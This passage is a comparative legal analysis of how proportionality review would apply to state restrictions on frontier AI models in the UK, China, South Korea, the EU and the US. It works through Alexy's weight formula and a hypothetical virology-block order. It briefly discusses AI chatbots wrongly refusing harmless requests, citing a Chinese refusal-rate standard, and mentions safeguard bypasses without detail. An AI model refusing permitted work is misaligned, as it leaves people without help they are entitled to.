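Bank Mellat won on the substance by five votes to four. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the majority found that the risk of handling money for weapons programmes was inherent in international banking and no greater at Bank Mellat than at comparable banks. It also found that the Treasury had not explained why it singled out Bank Mellat. Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* quotes Lord Sumption, who wrote the lead judgment, as calling the Treasury's order against the bank "irrational in its incidence",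 because the government relied on ordinary financial sanctions and risk warnings for the other banks. The majority also objected that the Treasury defended the order in court with reasons that ministers had not given Parliament. The four dissenting judges thought there were good reasons for sparing the other Iranian banks and that the Treasury deserved a wide margin of judgment.

### An order against one AI company

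If Parliament lets ministers halt models, a minister might use the power against one company after a report that someone has bypassed its model's safeguards. The company's best response would be to try the same technique on its competitors' models. If they give the same dangerous help, the risk is common to the whole class of models, as the weapons-finance risk was common to banking, and the minister would have to explain why only one company must stop. Anthropic's comparison tests in June produced almost exactly this evidence about Fable 5.

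The minister could reply that a small flaw in the company's safeguards is more worrying because its model is much stronger than the rest. An American official said something similar in June. This would be a better answer than the Treasury's if tests support it and the minister gave it at the time of the order. A government that cited espionage in the order and a faulty filter in court would be open to the majority's other objection.

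The bank also won on a second ground, lack of notice, by six votes to three. The Court held that anyone whom an order specifically targets should have a chance to respond first, unless that is impractical or would defeat the order's purpose. The Treasury gained nothing from secrecy, because the bank could rearrange its affairs just as easily after the order as before it. Similarly, a confidential call to an AI company before an order wouldn't alert attackers. Urgency might excuse a short deadline, but a developer usually has to be told about a known bypass anyway to fix it. Customers would probably have no right to respond first, because the order isn't aimed at them.

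A company can't count on a sympathetic court, however. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the freezing of assets belonging to Eugene Shvidler, a British-American businessman whom the government had sanctioned after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Dechert's *UK Supreme Court Sets a High Bar for Challenges to Sanctions Designations* reports that the judges unanimously confirmed the *Bank Mellat* test, and that only Lord Leggatt thought the government had failed to show a rational connection between the freeze and its aims. Zybutz's (2025) *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* explains that the court judges proportionality for itself but still gives the executive wide discretion over how to respond to Russia. An order against an AI company would resemble *Bank Mellat* in singling out one firm and *Shvidler* in resting on predictions that judges find hard to check,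 so the company would probably need solid comparative tests to win.

A challenger would also need a right to rely on. British courts normally apply the full proportionality test only where a right under the European Convention on Human Rights is at stake or a statute calls for proportionality. Bank Mellat could invoke the Convention's protection of property even though it was Iranian, whereas a foreign company outside the United States cannot invoke the US Constitution in this way. A British programmer who lost access to a chatbot would have a much weaker claim, and a judge might ask only whether the decision was irrational. Before Brexit, the programmer could sometimes have relied on the EU's general principle of proportionality.

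### China registers services

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in 2023, apply to providers that serve people in mainland China. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice this covers nearly every general chatbot. The CAC has also added a separate registration for large models, which includes tests by officials before launch and goes beyond the procedure in the Measures. An app that builds on a registered model goes through a lighter local procedure. The CAC publishes the names of approved services and had registered 302 by the end of 2024.

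A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 describes the assessment. It lists 31 types of risk, from calls to overthrow the state to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and may refuse at most 5% of a sample it should answer. A cap on wrong refusals would be useful for reviewing Anthropic's classifiers, but this one mostly stops chatbots from dodging subjects such as Chinese history and culture, because the second sample consists largely of questions about them. It does little for a security engineer whose harmless request gets blocked.

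The Measures require services from abroad to meet Chinese rules but don't ban any by name. The CAC can have services that don't comply blocked. The result is close to a ban, since China's internet filters block ChatGPT and Claude and no American chatbot appears to have completed registration. American companies also refuse Chinese customers, so a researcher in Shanghai would be refused access to Claude even if China stopped blocking it.

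China's rules make it easier to publish weights than to run a public chatbot. The Measures exempt research and development that doesn't serve the public, so a laboratory can upload a model without registering it, but anyone who later builds a public service on it in China has to register. Irreversibility would suggest stricter rules for publishing weights, because officials can suspend a service but can't recall a file. The exemption makes more sense if the state mainly worries about what chatbots tell Chinese users than if it worries about cyberattacks. The draft export controls of October 2026 move towards addressing cyberattacks.

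China has been preparing a general AI law for years. The State Council, its cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that the national planning agency promised on 31 July to speed up work on the law. Officials repeated the promise in early November and set out plans for safety standards covering development through deployment. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, the law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, but officials gave no timetable. Standards are moving faster. China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards as of August, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

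### Does proportionality bind Chinese officials?

Chinese law applies proportionality to some extent, mostly when an official decides a single case. The Supreme People's Court came close to the European necessity step in the 1999 case *Huifeng v Harbin Planning Bureau*. A company had built more floors than its permit allowed, and they hid part of a protected building on Harbin's main historic street. The city's planners ordered the company to tear down more than was needed to restore the view. The Court cut the order back, reasoning that officials should achieve their purpose with the least possible harm to the person concerned.

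China has written ideas similar to proportionality into several laws. Article 5 of the Administrative Compulsion Law of 2011 forbids coercive measures where non-coercive ones would achieve the purpose. Since May 2015, courts have also been able to annul "manifestly inappropriate" decisions, which allows some review of their substance.

Chinese scholars disagree about the scope of the proportionality principle. Yu Lingyun, who helped bring the German doctrine into Chinese administrative law, set out its three classic steps in a 2002 article. Liu Quan argued in the journal *China Legal Science* in 2014 that judges should first ask whether the purpose itself is legitimate. This added step would be useful for AI rules with aims as broad as preventing "the improper spread of technology", because a measure with such a broad purpose can hardly fail the later steps. Yang Dengfeng proposed in the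 same journal in 2016 that a single proportionality principle should replace the vaguer standard of reasonableness, which suggests that courts were not already applying the principle in all cases.

In China, the main obstacle to a proportionality challenge is getting to court. Chinese judges can't annul regulations or ministerial rules such as the Interim Measures, and the Administrative Litigation Law bars them from reviewing acts of defence and diplomacy. Under the Data Security Law, national security review decisions are final. An exporter refused a licence under the Export Control Law can ask for an administrative review, but that decision is also final. A company could sue over a refused chatbot registration, but none appears to have done so, perhaps because it will need the same office's approval for its next model. Proportionality therefore constrains city planners more than it constrains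 the officials who matter most for frontier AI.

### South Korea's law for the largest models

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. For models above its compute threshold that also meet further criteria set by the Ministry of Science and ICT, Article 32 requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling accidents, and report to the ministry. The Act also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative. It does not limit who may use a model, by nationality or otherwise.

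The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint the representative, or ignoring an order. A developer that skips its risk assessment can therefore be fined only if it also ignores an order to carry one out. The EU's maximum fine for a provider with €20 billion in turnover is more than 30,000 times as high.

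The government also promised not to collect fines for at least the first year. When the Act took effect, officials reportedly thought that no model yet met all the criteria for the strictest duties. Rules this light would easily pass the necessity step. Suitability is more doubtful, because a foreign developer that kept a dangerous model on sale in South Korea could treat the maximum fine as a minor expense. But large companies rarely want an open dispute with a government whose market they value, so an order may work better than the size of the fine suggests.

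### Article 37(2) and the real-name ruling

Article 37(2) of South Korea's constitution allows the state to restrict freedoms and rights only by an Act, and only when necessary for national security, public order or public welfare. The restriction may not violate a right's essential content. The Constitutional Court reads this as a four-part test of legitimate purpose, appropriate means, least restriction and balance of interests. Since 2021 the General Act on Public Administration has required officials to apply a similar test in their everyday decisions. An order with no clear basis in an Act, like the American letter of 12 June, would be vulnerable in a Korean court even before the judge applied the four-part test.

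In 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court applied the proportionality test to a form of user vetting. To curb libel and abuse, a law required websites with more than 100,000 visitors a day to verify people's identity before letting them post. The Court unanimously struck it down, finding that illegal posts had not fallen noticeably and that users had moved to foreign sites the law didn't reach. The state could also have used milder tools, such as tracing offenders through their internet addresses and removing posts afterwards. The judges also noted that the law burdened foreigners who lacked a Korean resident number.

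A scheme that checked everyone's identity before they could use any chatbot would probably fail for the same reasons. Vetting users of a model that writes working exploits is easier to defend, because nobody can take back an exploit that a criminal has copied, whereas deleting a libellous post from a website undoes at least part of the harm. The argument about users moving abroad still applies, and it gets stronger as foreign open-weight models catch up.

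Foreigners have less protection than the 2012 ruling suggests. The Court recognises that they hold the rights that belong to every human being, but it treats some rights, such as the freedom to choose an occupation, as mainly for citizens. A Vietnamese engineer in Seoul who lost access to a model at work might therefore get less protection from the test than a Korean colleague.

South Korea's privacy commission imposed a graded restriction on DeepSeek in February 2025. It found shortcomings in how the company's app handled personal data and had the company suspend new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, although the commission advised caution. Downloads resumed in late April, about ten weeks later, after DeepSeek had made changes. The measure concerned data, but its design would also suit restrictions on dangerous capabilities, because it applied only to new users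 and everyone knew the conditions for lifting it.

### Five jurisdictions side by side

| | Who is restricted | By what criterion | Are the criteria public? | What milder steps come first? | Who can review the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of general-purpose models; users only if a model is restricted or recalled | Systemic risk, presumed above a compute threshold | Mostly; the Act leaves "necessary and appropriate" undefined | Information requests, evaluations, binding commitments | EU courts |
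| United States | All "foreign persons" in June 2026; users outside the partner list during a staged release | Nationality and residence status; officials' and developers' choice of partners | Some export rules are; the review framework is not | Informal requests; no law demands them | Federal courts, on narrow grounds |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, under any frontier AI law | None yet | Nothing to publish | Voluntary testing | Courts, with the four questions if a protected right or a statute brings them in |
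| China | Providers of public AI services, including foreign ones | Security assessment and registration, covering political content as well as safety | The standard is; officials' own tests are not | Warnings and correction orders before suspension, but registration comes before launch | Higher authorities, then courts for single decisions; no court for ministerial rules or national security reviews |
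| South Korea | Developers of the largest models | Compute threshold plus the ministry's further criteria | Yes | Reports, then correction orders | Administrative courts and the Constitutional Court |

Of the five jurisdictions in the table, only the United States formally uses nationality as a criterion for individual users. The other four either direct their rules at companies or have no rules, and a user's nationality hardly matters. Companies can still discriminate where the state doesn't, as American developers do with Chinese customers.

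Published criteria and independent review do not always go together. China publishes percentages for refusals, but a company has almost nowhere to complain about them. Britain has published nothing that a court could hold a minister to, but its judges would closely scrutinise an order against one firm. A refused applicant would probably find a judge more useful than a detailed standard, since the judge can at least demand the missing reasons, though the standard may be more useful to a developer planning next year's model.

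In several rows, the written rule is a poor guide to practice. The US review of new models is formally voluntary, but *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models. A White House official denied that it approves releases. These accounts could both be true if officials decide only which companies get access first, though the effect on a company left off the list would be much the same. The European Commission, by contrast, has strong powers to restrict models but does not appear to have used them. South Korea's Act is in force, but its fines are on hold.

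The table also doesn't show that everyone outside the United States depends on decisions made there. Companies in Seoul and London lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June because of a letter from Washington. Article 37(2) did not help the Korean companies, because no Korean authority had done anything that a Korean court could annul. The British government was in the same position in September, when its testers lost early access to new models, and it regained that access through diplomacy.

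## Can balancing cope with catastrophic risk and thin evidence?

Balancing can cope with thin evidence, because a judge can demand better proof for heavier restrictions. It copes less well with catastrophe. A coarse scale of harm gives a catastrophe too little weight, while on a finer scale a government can win by naming a terrible outcome. Time limits, review dates and a duty to test the danger make a wrong decision less harmful, but they don't solve this problem.

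### The weight formula

EU judges seldom explain how they weigh a burden against a benefit. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, proposed a fraction for the purpose, which he calls the weight formula. Each side of a case gets three scores:

- **I**, the importance of what that side stands to lose in this case: 1 for light, 2 for moderate, 4 for serious.
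- **W**, its abstract weight, meaning its importance apart from any particular case. The right to life, for example, weighs more than a general freedom to do as one likes.
- **R**, the reliability of the evidence: 1 if it is certain, 1/2 if it is plausible, 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

Weight of the aim = (I × W × R for the aim) / (I × W × R for the right)

Alexy usually puts the right in the numerator, so a result above 1 favours the right. With the aim there instead, it favours the restriction.

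Suppose a government cuts off access to a model for several months to prevent a serious harm (4), on weak evidence (1/4). Users are certain (1) to suffer a moderate interference (2). If both sides have the same abstract weight, the weights cancel out and the result is (4 × 1/4) / (2 × 1) = 0.5, so the restriction fails. If the evidence were plausible (1/2), the result would be (4 × 1/2) / (2 × 1) = 1. This is a draw, and the state may then act or refrain, as Alexy explains in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*.

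The table gives the result for every combination when the harm is serious and the abstract weights are equal.

| Burden on users | Weak evidence (1/4) | Plausible evidence (1/2) | Certain evidence (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1, draw | 2, passes | 4, passes |
| Moderate (2) | 0.5, fails | 1, draw | 2, passes |
| Serious (4) | 0.25, fails | 0.5, fails | 1, draw |

On Alexy's reading, Germany's Constitutional Court reached a draw of this kind when it upheld the criminal ban on cannabis. The judges considered the lawmakers' assumptions about the drug's dangers uncertain but "maintainable", which corresponds to a reliability of 1/2. Alexy infers from the ban's survival that the interference with liberty can't have scored more than 2. A judge could also reason backwards deliberately, choosing the scores to suit a result. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* also finds that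 his account only partly fits the Court's case law and doesn't suit the decisions that strike down a statute.

### A catastrophe scores only 4

The highest score on the scale is 4, so a pandemic that kills millions scores 4, and a hack that closes one hospital for a week might too. Losing a useful AI model for a few months scores 2. A catastrophe therefore counts only twice as much as a moderate inconvenience, and weak evidence for the catastrophe is enough to cancel that difference.

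Alexy has two partial answers. First, abstract weights can differ, so a threat to life can start with a higher W than a threat to business. Second, he describes a finer scale that divides light, moderate and serious into three grades each, with values that double at every step from 1 to 256. He wants the values to rise steeply to protect rights against trivial reasons. For example, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street would score 256 to 1 in favour of freedom.

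The same climb helps a government that fears a catastrophe. On the nine-step scale the cut-off model gives (256 × 1/4) / 16 = 4, so the restriction passes easily even on the weakest evidence. Only an interference of 128 or more, a grade suited to something like a long prison sentence, would defeat it, so hardly any access control could fail. Alexy accepts that the reliability scale could be finer too. If it ran down to 1/64 for bare speculation, the restriction would score 0.25 and fail. The outcome in catastrophic cases depends on how many grades of reliability the judge recognises, which the formula does not fix.

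Reliability is also different from probability. If scientists agree, on reliable evidence, that a disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening this year, R is 1 even though the disaster is very unlikely. The formula has no separate variable for that chance, so a judge would have to lower the importance score to reflect it. The usual method would be to multiply the chance by the damage, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths would count as 100 expected deaths.

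Gasiola and colleagues think such averages can hide rare but extreme harms. In their reading of the EU AI Act, lawmakers considered how severe a harm would be before they considered how likely it was. They also point out that the probability of harm depends on what one counts. If one request in a billion leads to serious harm, and users send a billion requests a year, the chance of at least one such harm in the year is about 63%. A developer and a regulator could therefore correctly cite very different probabilities for the same risk.

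A clean test record is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company that estimates risk only from the failures it has seen can keep its estimate low by testing less.

### Can judges compare security with research at all?

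Some legal scholars think balancing itself is confused. *Rights in the Balance* (Mathews 2017) reviews a book by one of them, Francisco Urbina, who argues that values such as national security and free expression have no common property by which a judge could measure them. Urbina compares the judge to someone choosing between a small, pretty house and a large, ugly one. He thinks the buyer can toss a coin or follow a feeling but can't conclude that one house is better overall. Another critic, Stavros Tsakyrakis, argues that proportionality only appears to avoid moral reasoning.

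Alexy replies that judges compare how much each thing matters under the constitution, not the things themselves, and that a three-step scale is enough for this. The numbers on the scale stand for claims, such as "this interference is serious", which a judge has to defend with arguments, including moral ones. Barak (2012), a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, uses marginal social importance as the common measure, meaning what society gains from this particular restriction and what it loses in this particular right. This makes the comparison more manageable, since a judge need only weigh the benefit of one more month of suspension against the harm of one more month without the model. Urbina doubts that such composite measures help, because their components remain incommensurable.

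Mathews sides with the judges. People sensibly compare unlike things, as when they choose a slightly less attractive house because it has twice as many bedrooms. Ríos Carrillo, in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, also thinks the method survives the objection, though he disagrees with some of its defenders. The objection probably has less force against access controls than against most restrictions, because much of the burden they impose is itself a loss of security. The attacks a ban prevents are the same kind of harm as the attacks it causes by slowing repairs. The loss to scientific research is harder to compare with attacks.

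The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had a different worry. He argued that if rights are weighed like any other interest, the "fire wall" that protects them from ordinary policy arguments collapses, and judges weigh by habit or whim. Alexy (2003), in *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, responds with a case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks, which the Constitutional Court treated as a serious interference with free expression. The Court found the first phrase, one of a string of silly jokes about people's names, at most moderately harmful, so it held that the award was disproportionate. It found that the second phrase humiliated him and upheld the award for it. Alexy's answer to the charge of whim is that each step has a stated reason that others can attack.

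Alexy replies to Habermas that rights gain strength faster than the interference with them grows. This protects rights against weak reasons, as in the cigar stub example, but not against catastrophic ones, whose weight grows just as fast. Habermas's worry that balancing removes the fire wall around rights therefore seems right in the cases that matter most here. EU law keeps part of the wall by forbidding any limitation that destroys the essence of a Charter right, however grave the threat.

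Mattias Kumm, another defender, sees the last step as courts requiring officials to justify themselves to the people who bear the burden, roughly as Socrates questioned the authorities of Athens. Urbina thinks this leaves judges to settle disputes without any law to guide them. Mathews replies that the constitutional text, earlier cases and the specific question all constrain the judge. Earlier cases help little with AI, though, because there are so few.

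*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* records the jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's opposite complaint from the 1990s, that balancing lets judges take over decisions that belong to parliament. Alexy replies that draws leave elected lawmakers free to choose. Draws are common on a scale with only three steps.

### Precaution and the harm it can do

Under EU law, the precautionary principle lets officials act before the evidence is complete. In a 2000 communication, the European Commission wrote that officials may rely on it when a scientific evaluation has identified a possible danger but can't determine the risk with enough certainty. Their measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar ones. Officials should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, review the measure as the science develops, and be able to say who must produce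 the missing evidence.

The courts have accepted drastic measures on this basis. In 1996 the Commission banned all exports of British beef, after government advisers linked mad cow disease to a fatal brain disease in people. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998, holding that the institutions did not have to wait until a danger was fully apparent. It also noted that the ban was a temporary emergency measure.

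In *Pfizer* (2002), the EU's lower court said that a measure can't rest on a purely hypothetical risk. The EU had banned an antibiotic from animal feed for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people, and the court upheld the ban even though the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. The ruling sets a minimum standard of evidence, which the weight formula lacks. A government that could only imagine how a model might cause a pandemic would fail this standard before anyone assigned a score.

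The standard objection to the precautionary principle is that it ignores the risks of precaution itself. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the principle, taken literally, forbids everything, since both action and inaction carry risks. With AI, a ban delays defenders repairing software and researchers looking for treatments, and people can die because of those delays too.

EU law addresses part of this objection. In 2018 the General Court annulled the Commission's restrictions on the pesticide fipronil, which were meant to protect bees, because the Commission had not assessed the consequences of imposing them. The court relied on the Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle. Under this ruling, a ministry that suspended an AI model would have to count the repairs that the suspension delayed.

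Such a count can change whether a suspension is justified. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders use a model to fix 300 serious flaws a month, and that each month a fix is delayed adds a 1-in-1,000 chance that criminals will use the flaw in a damaging attack. A one-month suspension delays 300 fixes by a month and causes 0.3 attacks on average. If it also removes a 5% chance of one attack ten times as damaging, it prevents the equivalent of 0.5 attacks, so it is worthwhile. A two-month suspension delays the first 300 fixes by two months and the next 300 by one, causing 0.9 attacks on average. If the second month prevents nothing more, the longer suspension does more harm than good.

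### How much risk reduction is enough?

Precaution is a reason to reduce a risk, but it doesn't determine how far to reduce it. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examines this problem in the drafts of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no mention of cost. The European Parliament preferred a reasonableness standard that allowed providers to consider costs and benefits.

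Fraser and Bello y Villarino had evidence of how the strict wording works, because EU law already used it for medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an industry standard that let manufacturers consider cost. After the standard changed, the bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew how far risk had to be reduced before a product could go on sale. Some consultants advised clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document. Companies still made trade-offs under the strict rule, but it encouraged them to hide them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a reasonableness standard would be cheaper and more trustworthy, provided that regulators give detailed guidance and the people affected have a say in what counts as acceptable.

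The final Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, but covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or information. This compromise doesn't apply to frontier models as such, but access controls need a similar limit. A duty to reduce misuse "as far as possible" always leads to the most burdensome end of Mougan and colleagues' curve of burden and effectiveness, because one more exclusion can nearly always stop one more attacker. Negligence law offers a more useful stopping point, since judges ask whether the burden of a further precaution would outweigh the harm it is likely to prevent.

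### What procedure can add

Procedure helps because a shorter, more reversible restriction is a lighter burden and so needs less proof. In the table above, weak evidence of a serious harm supports a light burden but not a moderate one. A two-week pause might be a light burden for most users, but a six-month pause would not be. So an authority with weak evidence of a serious harm can impose a short pause at once, but it needs better evidence to extend it.

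Time limits only work if renewal is difficult. Twelve consecutive 14-day orders last almost half a year. The authority should therefore have to bring new evidence for each renewal, and an order should end on its review date unless someone justifies it again.

A duty to gather data produces the missing evidence. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a model has a universal bypass, and that two weeks of expert testing would find it 80% of the time if it exists. If the testers find nothing, the chance drops to (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95), or about 1%. Without the tests, officials would still put the chance at 5% after two weeks and would probably renew the order. The authority should pay for the testing or assign it to the provider, since users can't do it.

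Reversible steps should come first. Suspending a hosted model is easier to undo than publishing weights, but it can't be undone completely. A suspension delays repairs that defenders would have made with the model, and some attackers will use the delay.

Written reasons and an appeal address a different problem, which is that officials can be wrong or change their justification. Written reasons commit officials to the aim they gave on the day of the order. An appeal lets the provider and its users correct the officials' facts, but it has to be quick, because a judgment two years after a two-week order helps only the next applicant.

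Good procedure doesn't make an excessive order proportionate. A ministry could state its reasons, hold its reviews and still shut out thousands of harmless researchers for no gain. If judges checked only the paperwork, officials would learn to satisfy them with paperwork alone. Courts should still ask for themselves whether a milder measure was available.

### An invented emergency order

Suppose a university laboratory tells an EU country's health ministry that a new hosted model helped two students complete a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The laboratory ran the experiment once and didn't try other models. The new model has 30 million users, including vaccine researchers. The ministry has the legal power to act, and its lawyers draft two orders.

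| | Broad order | Narrow order |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must do | Switch the model off for everyone | Block answers on virology, except for laboratories that already hold a biosafety licence |
| Reasons | "Public safety" | A written summary for the provider and the public; the full report for a judge |
| Duration | Until further notice | 14 days, renewable twice, each time on new evidence |
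| Appeal | None | A judge decides within five days |
| Evidence | No further steps | Independent testers repeat the experiment, with and without the model, and try its rivals |

On the three-step scale, the feared harm is serious (4) and the evidence for it is weak (1/4). An order's score is the product of these two numbers divided by the burden it imposes. The broad order imposes at least a moderate burden (2), so it scores at most 0.5 and fails. The narrow order imposes a light burden (1) and scores 1, so the ministry may issue it.

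The broad order passes the balancing step on the nine-step scale, with a score of 4. It might also pass the necessity step, because somebody could get around the virology block, which makes the narrow order slightly less effective. An EU court would still be unlikely to uphold the broad order, because the ministry gave no usable reasons, offered no remedy and never considered what vaccine researchers would lose. The narrow order passes on both scales.

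If the provider couldn't block virology separately, the ministry could defend switching off the whole model for perhaps three days while engineers built the block. The narrow order's other terms should stay the same. The US suspension in June lasted only 18 days, but it had no such terms.

The ministry's decision on day 14 depends on the tests. If the testers get the same result and rival models don't help the students, the evidence becomes plausible but hardly certain, because a proper trial needs hundreds of novices and more than two weeks. Plausible evidence supports a moderate burden, so the ministry could extend the block and widen it if necessary. If rival models give the same help, the block doesn't stop anyone from getting it and should lapse. The ministry would then need a rule for all such models.

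Balancing is hardest when a test is inconclusive. The burden on researchers without a licence grows each week while the evidence stays weak, so the order soon fails on the three-step scale. Officials who fear a pandemic will find that hard to accept, and on the nine-step scale they could keep the block in place indefinitely. The limit of two renewals is meant to prevent this. After 42 days the ministry would have to end the block or ask parliament for a law, and parliament is better placed than a ministry to decide how much unproven risk a country should accept.
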